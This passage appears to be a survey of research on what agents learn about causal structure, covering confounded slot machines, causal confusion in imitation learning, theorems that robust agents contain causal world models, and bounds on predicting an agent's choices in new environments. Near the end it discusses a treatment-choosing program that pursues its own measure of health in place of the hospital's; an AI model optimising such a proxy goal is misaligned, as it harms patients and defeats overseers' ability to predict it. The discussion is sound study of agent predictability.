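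A gambler can do better by asking how often the other machine would pay out, given the one they feel drawn to. Gamblers drawn to machine 1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. For them, machine 2 pays out with probability (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. Those drawn to machine 2 would also win 45% of the time on machine 1. So the best policy is always to play the machine they aren't drawn to. This wins three times as often as following their inclination, and they don't need to know about the sensors to do it.

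In symbols, an ordinary trial looks for the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The gambler should look for the action with the highest

E[Yₐ | X = x],

where x is the machine the gambler feels drawn to and Yₐ is the result they would get by playing a.

This question is counterfactual in form, because it concerns people who would otherwise have played x. An experiment can still settle it, because the inclination comes before the play. An experimenter can stop gamblers who are about to play, note which machine they were heading for, and then flip a coin to assign them a machine. With two machines, the observations and the ordinary trial together are enough to calculate the answer without this experiment. Half of the gamblers are drawn to each machine, so the trial's 0.30 is the average of the observed 0.15 and r, the unknown value for gamblers drawn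 to the other machine. That makes r 0.45. The same subtraction gave 0.31 for the robot's side-road days.

Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. Standard Thompson sampling had an average total regret of 150.47, about what you would expect from losing 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 on every play. A version that treated the inclination as one more observation had a regret of 11.03. Their own method also used the inclination, but it started with the observed payouts for following it and gave extra weight to whichever machine was ahead. Its regret was 0.94. Using the inclination therefore accounted for most of the reduction in regret.

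In a second set of payouts, machine 1 has the higher average in observational data (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 has the higher average in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). An agent that goes against its inclination averages 0.45, which is more than it would get by always playing either machine.

The inclination is useful evidence because the latent factors produced it, whereas in self-delusion the latent cause had no part in producing the agent's action. For the same reason, the casino trick would not help a newly built program that picks machines by its own method, unless it could find out which machine a gambler in its place would be drawn to, information the simulated players received as an input.

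### Copying the wrong cause

An agent that learns from recordings can also be wrong about what the expert was responding to. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this error in 2019 and called it causal confusion. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) illustrates it with a self-driving car at a traffic light. When the light turns green, the expert sets off, and so does the car in the next lane. "Go when the light is green" and "go when the car in the next lane goes" fit the recordings equally well, but an agent that learned the second rule would follow a neighbour through a red light.

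Unlike self-delusion, causal confusion can occur even if the learner sees everything the expert sees. The learner cannot use the recordings to tell the two rules apart, because following the light and following the neighbour lead to the same action in every recorded case. More recordings of careful drivers would not change this.

Ghosh and colleagues supply the missing cases by having each demonstrator act at random with probability σ and follow the expert's policy otherwise. They trained models to predict what happens next in three simulated coordination games, such as one in which agents must pass each other in a narrow corridor. They then tested the models on agents that behaved quite differently from the demonstrators. Prediction error fell as σ rose, by up to a factor of a hundred in one game. Adding more demonstrations at the same σ made little difference.

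Across the 1,240 trained models, those that had recovered a more accurate causal graph also tended to predict better in unfamiliar situations. But σ improved both, and the link disappeared among models trained at the same σ, so the correlation doesn't show that the graph improved prediction. A model without a graph did as well as one with a graph when both had access to the whole state. The graph helped when the models had access to only part of the state or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph gave worse results than no graph.

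Relying on randomness can require many demonstrations. The researchers estimate that the number needed grows like 1/σⁿ for n agents, though they prove this only for simple cases. At σ = 0.1, each additional agent multiplies the number by ten. Too much randomness also made the models perform worse when the layout changed. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using the method outside simulation without a separate safety layer, because a real car acting at random could cause harm.

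### Learning to experiment by watching

In all these examples, the learner is trying to learn about the system in the recordings. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a learner could instead learn from recordings how to investigate a new system. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

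Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph in each episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and observes how the others change. It is then told to make one variable as large as possible, works out the best intervention from what it has seen, and carries it out. The learner trains only on recordings of this expert, by predicting its next action.

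In every training episode, D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables. The learner then acted in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the new link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of four simpler rules that would also have earned some reward, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. Two of the four rules used only correlations.

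In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner correctly experimented on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could also continue such a strategy from a few examples in its prompt, if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The learner never acted during training, but it learned a procedure from the recordings and used it to intervene on the new graph, which is how it discovered an effect that was absent from its data. Follow-up experiments confirmed that it had to intervene at test time rather than merely observe the new system.

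The recordings were also unusually good. They contained real experiments. The expert carried these out in a fixed order before it knew anything about the graph, so no latent factor influenced both its experiments and their results. Everything the expert learned later came from results the learner could also see. An expert who already knew the graph, like the one who knows which box holds the prize, would not have needed to experiment.

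It is less clear how often learners pick up such strategies from messier data. In an earlier study by Kosoy and colleagues, imitation did poorly on a related task, and a more elaborate method did somewhat better only when forced to explore. Lampinen and colleagues also report that written explanations can help even when two possible causes always occur together in the training data. This too is compatible with the theorem, because the explanations add causal information that the recordings lack.

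### Does it help to build in causal structure?

If a log contains many random interventions, an ordinary predictive model can learn their effects. Madapathi tested whether a model with built-in causal structure still has an advantage. The tests used seven random simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each training log had 10,000 steps. At about half of these steps, the program set a randomly chosen variable to a random value.

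The structured model learned a separate rule for each variable and a graph of which variables affect which. When an action set a variable, it replaced that variable's rule. A planner used this model, or one of three without such structure, to predict the results of six possible actions over three steps. It rejected any action predicted to be unsafe and took no action if none remained. The table shows how often the planner chose unsafe actions, scaled so that 0 is the rate for a planner using the true system and 1 is the rate for a planner using a model in which actions change nothing. The middle row gives the best result among the unstructured models.

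| Model | 10 variables, sets one | 10 variables, sets two | 20 variables, sets one | 20 variables, sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, uses the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Structured, learns its own latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise. The structured model's advantage is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. It can predict these by combining rules it learned separately. It also seems to do better in the larger systems, though there were only two.

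The last row shows that causal structure can hurt if it connects the wrong variables. This model had to learn its own latent variables, and nothing ensured that its third latent variable corresponded to the third real one. When the planner set one of them, the effect in the model differed from that of the real action. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold improvement in safety, but Madapathi withdrew that result after finding that the model had learned an empty graph.

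Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study language-model agents that work with several connected tools or services. An agent in an online shop may repeatedly see a shipment follow a payment update. If something hidden triggers both, the agent will wrongly expect a shipment when it changes the payment record itself. Song and Cai prove that even a model that predicts the log perfectly has a minimum error when it predicts the effects of such actions. With squared errors, this minimum is the squared difference between the average outcome after the action in the log and the average outcome the action causes. The error can spread to other modules. If the next module doubles it, the squared error quadruples, but if it spreads along two paths with opposite effects, it may cancel out.

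Their method, Causal Compose, looks for cases in which one module's action is followed by a response in another, and adds a link to the graph if the pattern is consistent. They calculate how many trials per link are enough to find all true links with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ ln(number of links/δ) / (q · r),

where q is the chance that the agent performs the action in a trial and r is the chance of detecting the response. With 10 links, δ = 0.05, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this gives 14 trials. The guarantee covers missed links but not false ones. That matters because the method treats the agent's ordinary actions as if they were interventions, and a hidden cause that triggers both the action and the response could also produce a consistent pattern. In their experiments, causal structure helped most with structured tool use, where the links between modules directly determine which actions are possible.

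### The wall that nobody touched

A structured model can combine rules it has learned, but it can't learn a rule from data in which that rule never applies. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. They gave a language model a short description of an environment and a few recordings from it. The model wrote a program to simulate the environment and revised it until it fitted the recordings. A planner then used the program to choose actions.

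In one environment, a gripper moves along a row of three stacks of blocks. An attempted move past the end of the row leaves it where it is. But the 780 recorded steps include no such attempt, and the description didn't mention the rule. A program in which the gripper reappears at the other end fits the recordings equally well.

After learning from the recordings, eight of ten runs had the right rule and two had the wrong one. The recordings contained no evidence either way, so the eight correct results may reflect the language model's prior about walls. Each run then went through three episodes of acting in the environment and revising its program. Neither wrong program improved. The revisions introduced the wrong rule into three of the eight correct programs and later removed it from only one of those three.

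The error affected only what happens at the ends of the row, but the agent's average reward was zero in the 11 episodes with the wrong rule. In the 19 episodes with a correct program, the average was 0.257, about the same as with the true rules. Under the wrong rule, moving left from the first stack would take the agent straight to the third, so the planner chose that over making two moves to the right. The agent therefore kept pushing against the wall, and 38% of its actions changed nothing, compared with 6% under a correct program.

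A similar error did little damage in another environment, where the agent had to avoid lava. In reality the agent can step into the lava, which ends the episode, but in half of the runs the program treated the lava as impossible to enter. Stepping into it was never the best action under either rule, so the planner had no reason to choose it. The agent earned an average of 0.457 in these runs, against 0.514 in the runs with a correct program.

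## Must an agent that copes with changed environments have learned their causal structure?

The wall and lava examples suggest that an error in an agent's model does harm only where it affects what the agent should do. So if an agent does well however its environment changes, its model should contain little error.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) treat a distribution shift, a change in the process that generates the agent's environment, as an intervention. They measure performance by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. They prove that if an agent's regret stays small under a large enough family of shifts, its policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of the environment and the associated probabilities. For an optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact.

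### Reading a probability from a switch

Suppose an agent that can't see the highway has to guess whether it is clear, and gets 1 point for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent is good at this task and guesses "clear", we can infer only that the highway is more likely to be clear than not.

To learn more, we tell the agent that someone will ice over the highway with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. We then ask for its guess at many values of q. If the road is normally clear with probability p, it is now clear with probability (1 − q)p. An optimal agent guesses "clear" while this is above 1/2 and "icy" once it is below. At the point where it switches, both guesses are equally good, so

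(1 − q)p = 1/2, which gives p = 1/(2(1 − q)).

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8, so we can work out how often the highway is clear without observing it.

An agent that isn't quite optimal may switch a little early or late. The guess "clear" is worth (1 − q)p and "icy" is worth 1 − (1 − q)p, so they differ by 2(1 − q)p − 1. If the agent's regret is at most 0.05, it can switch anywhere that this difference is between −0.05 and 0.05. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the regret would double the width of this range. Richens and Everitt prove that the error also grows in proportion to regret in the general case, as long as the regret is small.

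### From one switch to a whole graph

The same method can find out what causes the ice. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), work through an example in which one hidden variable affects another. Applied to the highway, their numbers would mean that the road is clear after 90% of mild nights and 30% of cold ones. The agent still guesses only the state of the road. We now tell it that the night will be cold, or mild, because somebody has made it so. As before, we add a probability q that someone forces the road into its less likely state:

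| Night | Forced with probability q | Agent switches at | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| as usual | ice | q = 0.375 | clear with probability 0.8 |
| made cold | clear road | q = 0.286 | icy with probability 0.7 |
| made mild | ice | q = 0.444 | clear with probability 0.9 |

The road is clear with probability 0.3 after a night made cold and 0.9 after a night made mild, so temperature affects ice. We can also work out m, the usual share of mild nights, from 0.9m + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.8, which gives m = 5/6. The agent never observed or guessed the temperature.

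Richens and Everitt's proof applies this to every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly:

1. Take a variable that affects the utility directly. Fix all the others by intervention and use switching points to find the probability of each of its values.
2. Change one of the fixed variables and repeat. If the probabilities change, draw an arrow from that variable. The arrow is a direct one, because everything else stayed the same.
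3. Move one step upstream, leaving free the chain of variables between the new variable and the utility. The probabilities along this chain are already known, so each switching point gives an equation with one unknown. Continue until there are no causes left.

Some variables, such as a thermometer reading, matter to the agent only as evidence. For these, the observer hides the agent's other observations and checks how its choices depend on the reading.

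If the agent has some regret, each probability has a range of error, and the observer draws an arrow only where two ranges don't overlap. The resulting graph has no false arrows but may lack weak ones. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. One exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average, since an agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to respond to that variable.

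The converse is true as well. An approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under all these shifts.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two latent yes-or-no variables. The reconstructed graphs were more accurate when the simulated agents were allowed less regret, but even with relatively high regret they were much more accurate than random guessing. These environments are about the smallest that could test the method, because two variables allow only three graphs: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow.

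### What the theorem requires of the agent

The agent in these examples knows about each shift. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the theorem stronger, since an agent that can cope with unannounced shifts could simply ignore the announcement, and so must have the same knowledge. This is correct, but often no agent can cope with unannounced shifts. If someone secretly ices the highway, an agent that can't see the road will guess as it did before, and no amount of causal knowledge would help.

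It also matters whether the agent may practise after each shift. A very simple learner could try both guesses for a while after every change and keep the better one. The guesses it settled on would switch at the same points, but it would get them from each new environment, without knowing anything about temperature or ice beforehand. Richens and Everitt therefore apply their result mainly to agents that adapt without retraining. For learners that do use new data, the theorem implies that the old and new data together must be enough to identify the causal graph.

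Suppose 60% of patients have a disease, and a hormone is high in 90% of them and in 10% of the others. A program learns from these records to diagnose patients by their hormone level. Then a new drug brings everyone's hormone level down to normal. If the disease raises the hormone, 60% of patients are still ill, and the program should guess "ill" for everyone. If the hormone causes the disease, only 14% will be ill, the same share as among patients with normal levels in the records (0.06/0.42), and the program should guess "healthy". The records fit both possibilities, so training on them alone can't guarantee that a program will cope with the drug. A program might still have the right graph thanks to a good prior, as most of the gripper programs had the right rule about walls.

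Another demanding condition is that the shifts must cover every variable that affects the utility, including latent ones. Richens and Everitt consider interventions that change a variable's values by a fixed rule, such as "always icy" or "swap icy and clear", and random mixtures of these. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To do well there from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem concerns a doctor who could cope with all such shifts, not just this one. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer shifts to have learned a less complete causal model, but they don't prove it.

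Finally, the best policy must depend on the environment. A delivery robot with tyres that grip ice should always take the highway, so we could not infer anything from its perfect record about what it knows of ice.

### When the agent's actions have effects

The original theorem assumes that decisions may affect the utility directly, but not by changing the environment. For example, guessing whether a road is icy doesn't change the road. The assumption holds for a program that classifies images, but not for one that drives a car.

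Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion still holds without this assumption. They use "mediation" to mean an action's influence on the utility through the environment. The workshop paper with the hidden-variable example, from the same year, describes an earlier version of the algorithm. In that paper, an agent controls a sprinkler and knows the month. The month affects the chance of rain, and rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the grass is wet. The agent gains utility from wet grass and loses some for using water.

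The algorithm can use the agent's optimal policies under different shifts to infer how the month affects rain. But the observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass. More generally, the workshop version assumes the observer knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. The observer must also know the utility function and the full list of variables, as in the original theorem. The observer can therefore learn how the rest of the environment works from the agent's policies, but must start out knowing the direct effects of the agent's actions.

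The workshop paper also covers several agents and repeated decisions. If the other agents follow fixed policies, the policies of one robust agent are enough to recover the causal model, which can then be used to calculate the best policies for the other agents. For repeated decisions, the algorithm uses two neighbouring time steps and treats the earlier decision as a chance variable, which is enough if the environment works the same way at every step. The time required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million joint settings.

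### Many goals in one environment

A household robot may get hundreds of different instructions while the house keeps working the same way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what a robot must know to carry them out. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen and the living room in either order and then returning to the charger.

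The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best policy would. Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that we can calculate P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of attempts. We ask a robot to try it ten times and let it choose between two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. The robot has to commit to one goal, and its actions show which. With r = 2, the first goal succeeds only 38% of the time, so an optimal robot chooses the second. With r = 3, the first goal succeeds 65% of the time, so the robot switches. We can infer from this switch that the door opens on between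 about 26% and 36% of attempts. More attempts would narrow the range.

For P = 0.3 and a perfect agent with n = 101, the general formula gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one has the same bound at n = 1,001. Pursuing very long goals therefore requires an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails. But the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent with n = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times P.

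Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal decided at the next step and still imply no bounds on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, agents were trained on varying amounts of random exploration. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the length of the goals an agent could handle with an average regret of at most 0.04. Good average performance may therefore be enough to recover the probabilities in practice, though this environment was tiny.

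The model recovered here contains less than a causal graph. Suppose flipping a switch lights a lamp and sounds a buzzer at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal involving the lamp and buzzer without knowing whether the lamp sets off the buzzer, but it would need to know this if somebody removed the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

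### When nobody announces the change

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that know their goal but not which of several environments they are in. They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each at that point.

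They also give a lower limit on the difference. Suppose the agent always reaches this point, a wrong action there reduces its reward by 1, and it earns at most 0.1 less than the best policy for each environment. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, it can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in either environment. The distributions of its memories in the two environments must therefore differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

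To illustrate this, Yamin and colleagues built a small world in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should go to, but in one of the two environments the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. They trained each kind of agent eight times, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state which controls it had. They also trained a network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal state and action:

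| Agent | Success rate | Controls identified on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting next position | Same error, ignoring internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, knows the controls | 1.00 | not given | 0.00 | 0.50 |
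| Recurrent, knows the controls | 0.78 | not given | 0.00 | 0.52 |

A recurrent agent carries an internal state from step to step. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent that had to infer the controls, because nothing in the corridor reveals them. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier could nearly always identify the controls from the agent's memory. The agent without memory scored below the 0.50 it would have got by always choosing the same arm. Its training had given it contradictory signals about what to do at the fork, and it often wavered there until time ran out. Missing information doesn't fully explain the recurrent agents' failures, since the one that was given the controls also scored only 0.78.

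The experiment fits the idea behind the theorem, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which goes straight up the correct arm. An agent reaching the fork for the first time can't know which control takes it up that arm, so it can't come close enough to the best policy in both environments for the theorem to apply.

A second theorem in the paper gives a condition under which memory also contains a model of what each action does. If the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of simple test goals, someone could approximately decode from it what will happen next after each action. But Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory can make these predictions, rather than deriving this from good performance. Since the test goals are in effect questions about the next state, the assumption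 already contains most of the conclusion.

An agent that starts with a causal model can handle unannounced shifts more directly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the probability of each combination of current state and past shift. The paper shows that this preserves the mathematical structure that some standard planning methods rely on.

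### In what sense has the agent learned a model?

An agent could consist of a long table in which one line reads "guess clear if q is below 0.375, otherwise guess icy". The figure 0.8 appears nowhere in the table, but anyone can calculate it from that line. Richens and Everitt would count the table as having learned the probability, because they show only that the agent's policies are "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the agent in their setup as a mechanism that takes in an intervention and returns a policy. The theorem doesn't depend on how the mechanism gets from one to the other. Richens and colleagues say that their own result doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

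A real agent is unlikely to be such a table, because the table would need a line for every shift, and the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. An agent that handles shifts it has never met must work out its answers from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect some sort of internal model, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The model need not look like a graph either, as the graph-free models of Ghosh and colleagues suggest.

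Looking inside an agent gives more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the predictions changed to match the altered board.

An older claim, usually credited to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which could mean doing the same thing in every state. The newer theorems avoid this weakness because they recover actual probabilities.

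They recover the environment's true probabilities only because they assume that the agent succeeds. If an agent is consistently wrong about how often the highway is clear, its switching point will reveal its mistaken figure. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm can recover an agent's beliefs in this way if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. But this assumes that the agent has a model. One can find beliefs and desires that would justify even completely random behaviour, which requires no knowledge. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as a topic for future work.

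Even a perfect agent's policies don't determine counterfactuals. Under every intervention, the useless treatment in the earlier randomised trial gives the same distribution of outcomes as one that saves half of the patients and kills the other half. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore has the same best policies in both cases, and its success under every possible shift would not show which case is true.

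Nobody has shown that a real agent fully meets the conditions of these theorems, so for existing systems they are most useful for showing what training can't guarantee. If the training data cannot identify the causal graph, no training method can guarantee that an agent will cope with every shift. An agent that has coped with many shifts has probably learned something about causes, but we can't tell from the theorems which parts of the graph it has right.

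## How far does past behaviour determine what an agent would do in a new situation?

In the last section, an observer could announce many different shifts and watch how the agent's choices changed. But often the only evidence is a record of what the agent did in one environment. For example, a hospital may have years of data on a program that chooses treatments and want to know what the program would choose for a new kind of patient. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much such a record implies about what an agent would do in a new situation.

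They assume that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own world model, which is a structural causal model that the observer cannot see. They also assume that the agent is grounded in the environment where it was trained. This means that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there:

P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)) for every decision d,

where P̂ is the agent's model, P is the real environment and v stands for the values of all the observed variables. A program with long training by trial and reward might come close to this.

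A grounded agent is easy to predict in its training environment, because the observer can calculate the best decision from the same data. The observer must see everything the agent sees, so the robot's log without the ice would not be enough, and must have some data on every decision, including the bad ones. In a new environment, however, two models that fit the training data equally well may imply different best decisions. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider every model that fits the data and look for conclusions that hold in all of them.

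### Two models of the same patients

In one example, a program chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The program gets a utility of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. A hospital now wants to use the program for patients who take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. The program has information about this drug.

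Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. The type is latent, so neither the program nor the observer can tell who belongs to which. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in training and then with the second drug, according to two different models:

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works with the second drug, model A | Works with the second drug, model B |
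|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | poor | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | poor | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |

The models agree on everything that happened in training, so a grounded program could have either one. With the second drug, model A gives treatment 0 an expected utility of 0.2 and treatment 1 an expected utility of 0.8. In model B the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. The program would choose treatment 1 if it had model A and treatment 0 if it had model B, and the observer can't tell which it has.

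The program can't tell which model is true either. If it has model B and model A is correct, it will choose treatment 0 and cure 20% of patients when it could have cured 80%. It would do this even though it understands its training environment perfectly and aims only to cure people.

### Bounding the preference gap

The observer can still say something about the program's expectations. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure. In the training data, patients who have good blood pressure and recover make up 20% of everyone given treatment 0 and 40% of everyone given treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. All of them might recover, or none might:

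| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the difference between two decisions' expected utilities according to the agent's model. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Since both lower bounds are negative, the agent might prefer either treatment. Without any data, both bounds would have been −1.

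The same reasoning gave the range from 72% to 98% for the robot on the highway. James Robins and Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind around 1990, and such bounds are now a standard tool when the data only partly determine the answer. The bounds in the example are tight, meaning that for each limit, some model that fits the data reaches it. Model B, for instance, gives exactly −0.4. No analysis of the same data can therefore narrow the range without further assumptions.

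### When can an observer rule out a decision?

An observer can rule out a decision if the best case for it is worse than the worst case for some alternative. Suppose the new environment fixes a variable at a value that a share p of the training cases already had, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect this variable. Among those cases, let s be the success rate of one decision and s* the success rate of another. The first decision is worth at least ps in the new environment, and the second is worth at most ps* + (1 − p). The observer can rule out the second if ps is larger than this, which means

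s − s* > (1 − p)/p.

| Share of training cases that already had the new value | Difference in success rates must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Two success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the condition can hold only if more than half of the training cases already had the new value. In the medical example, the share is 0.4, so no set of results could have made the program's choice predictable. Among patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half. This difference of 0.5 would meet the condition if more than two thirds of the patients had good blood pressure.

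The full theorem also covers agents that see something about each case before deciding, such as a patient's heart rate. The required difference is (1 − p) divided by the share of training cases that had both the new value and this heart rate. If 80% of patients have good blood pressure and half of those have a fast pulse, the required difference for patients with a fast pulse is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 instead of 0.25. Choices in rare situations are harder to predict, because the second drug might cause a fast pulse in everyone whose blood pressure it changes. An observer who knew that the drug doesn't affect the pulse could make better predictions.

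Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent has only two decisions to choose from. When it has more, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decisions ruled out are the dangerous ones.

The condition doesn't depend on which treatment the program preferred in training. The bounds depend on what followed from each decision, and they are the same for every grounded agent with the same goal. An observer who knows what followed from each decision can already predict the agent's preferences in training, so observing them adds no information. The agent's choices under announced shifts, like those in the last section, would add information, because each choice would rule out some of the models.

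### More environments and unspecified changes

Data from a second environment can narrow the bounds if the agent is grounded there too. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet, and 60% of patients in the ordinary records happened to have the right values of both. Success rates would then have to differ by more than 0.67 to determine the agent's choice. If there are also records from a trial that put everyone on the diet, and 90% of those patients had the right blood pressure, a difference of more than 0.11 in the trial records is enough. The threshold is lower because the trial already fixed diet, which leaves fewer cases with unobserved outcomes.

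Bellot and colleagues prove that additional environments never make the bounds wider. The observer can also combine environments, taking the worst case for one decision from one environment and the best case for another decision from a second environment.

So far the observer and the agent have both known exactly what would change. If they know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any preference gap from −1 to 1, however much training data there is. The change might give every patient the blood pressure they didn't have before, so that the records would contain no patient's response under the new conditions. A model in which treatment 0 now cures everybody and treatment 1 cures nobody would then fit the data, and so would the opposite model.

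Knowing what the new population looks like helps, even if nobody knows what made it different. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the level of blood pressure that 40% of patients had in training occurs in 90% of the new patients. Only 10% of patients now lack it, so at least three quarters of those who had it before must still have it, and their responses are known. For patients with this blood pressure, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.55. For treatment 0, the formula gives −1, which is no constraint. Bellot and colleagues note that the formula isn't always tight, and a direct calculation here gives −0.89.

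Knowing part of the causal graph can help much more. If the program's model has no latent common cause of blood pressure and recovery, the program will expect the second drug to make all patients respond like those who already had good blood pressure. It will therefore expect treatment 1 to cure everyone and treatment 0 to cure half, and will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues work through a weaker assumption, that there is no such common cause once we take account of another observed variable. This narrows the bounds without giving a single answer. Both assumptions are about the agent's model, which may differ in structure from the real environment.

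### Agents that make mistakes or want something else

Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds widen gradually as the agent's predictions in training become less accurate. If its probabilities for each treatment can be off by a total of 0.1, they estimate that the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. They found these figures by sampling random sets of probabilities, which tends to miss the extremes. The exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9.

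An agent may also fail to pick the best decision when two are nearly equal. If it reliably rejects a decision only when an alternative is better by more than λ, the required difference in success rates becomes (1 − p + λ)/p. With p = 0.8, increasing λ from 0 to 0.1 raises the required difference from 0.25 to 0.375.

A more serious problem arises if the program has learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the hospital's. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the bounds disappear. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when the hospital's measure shows recovery, the program's measure also does at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1 is then worth at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 by the program's measure. But treatment 0 could be worth as much as 1, because the program might also count patients as healthy when the hospital does not. The limits become −0.64 and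 −0.82.

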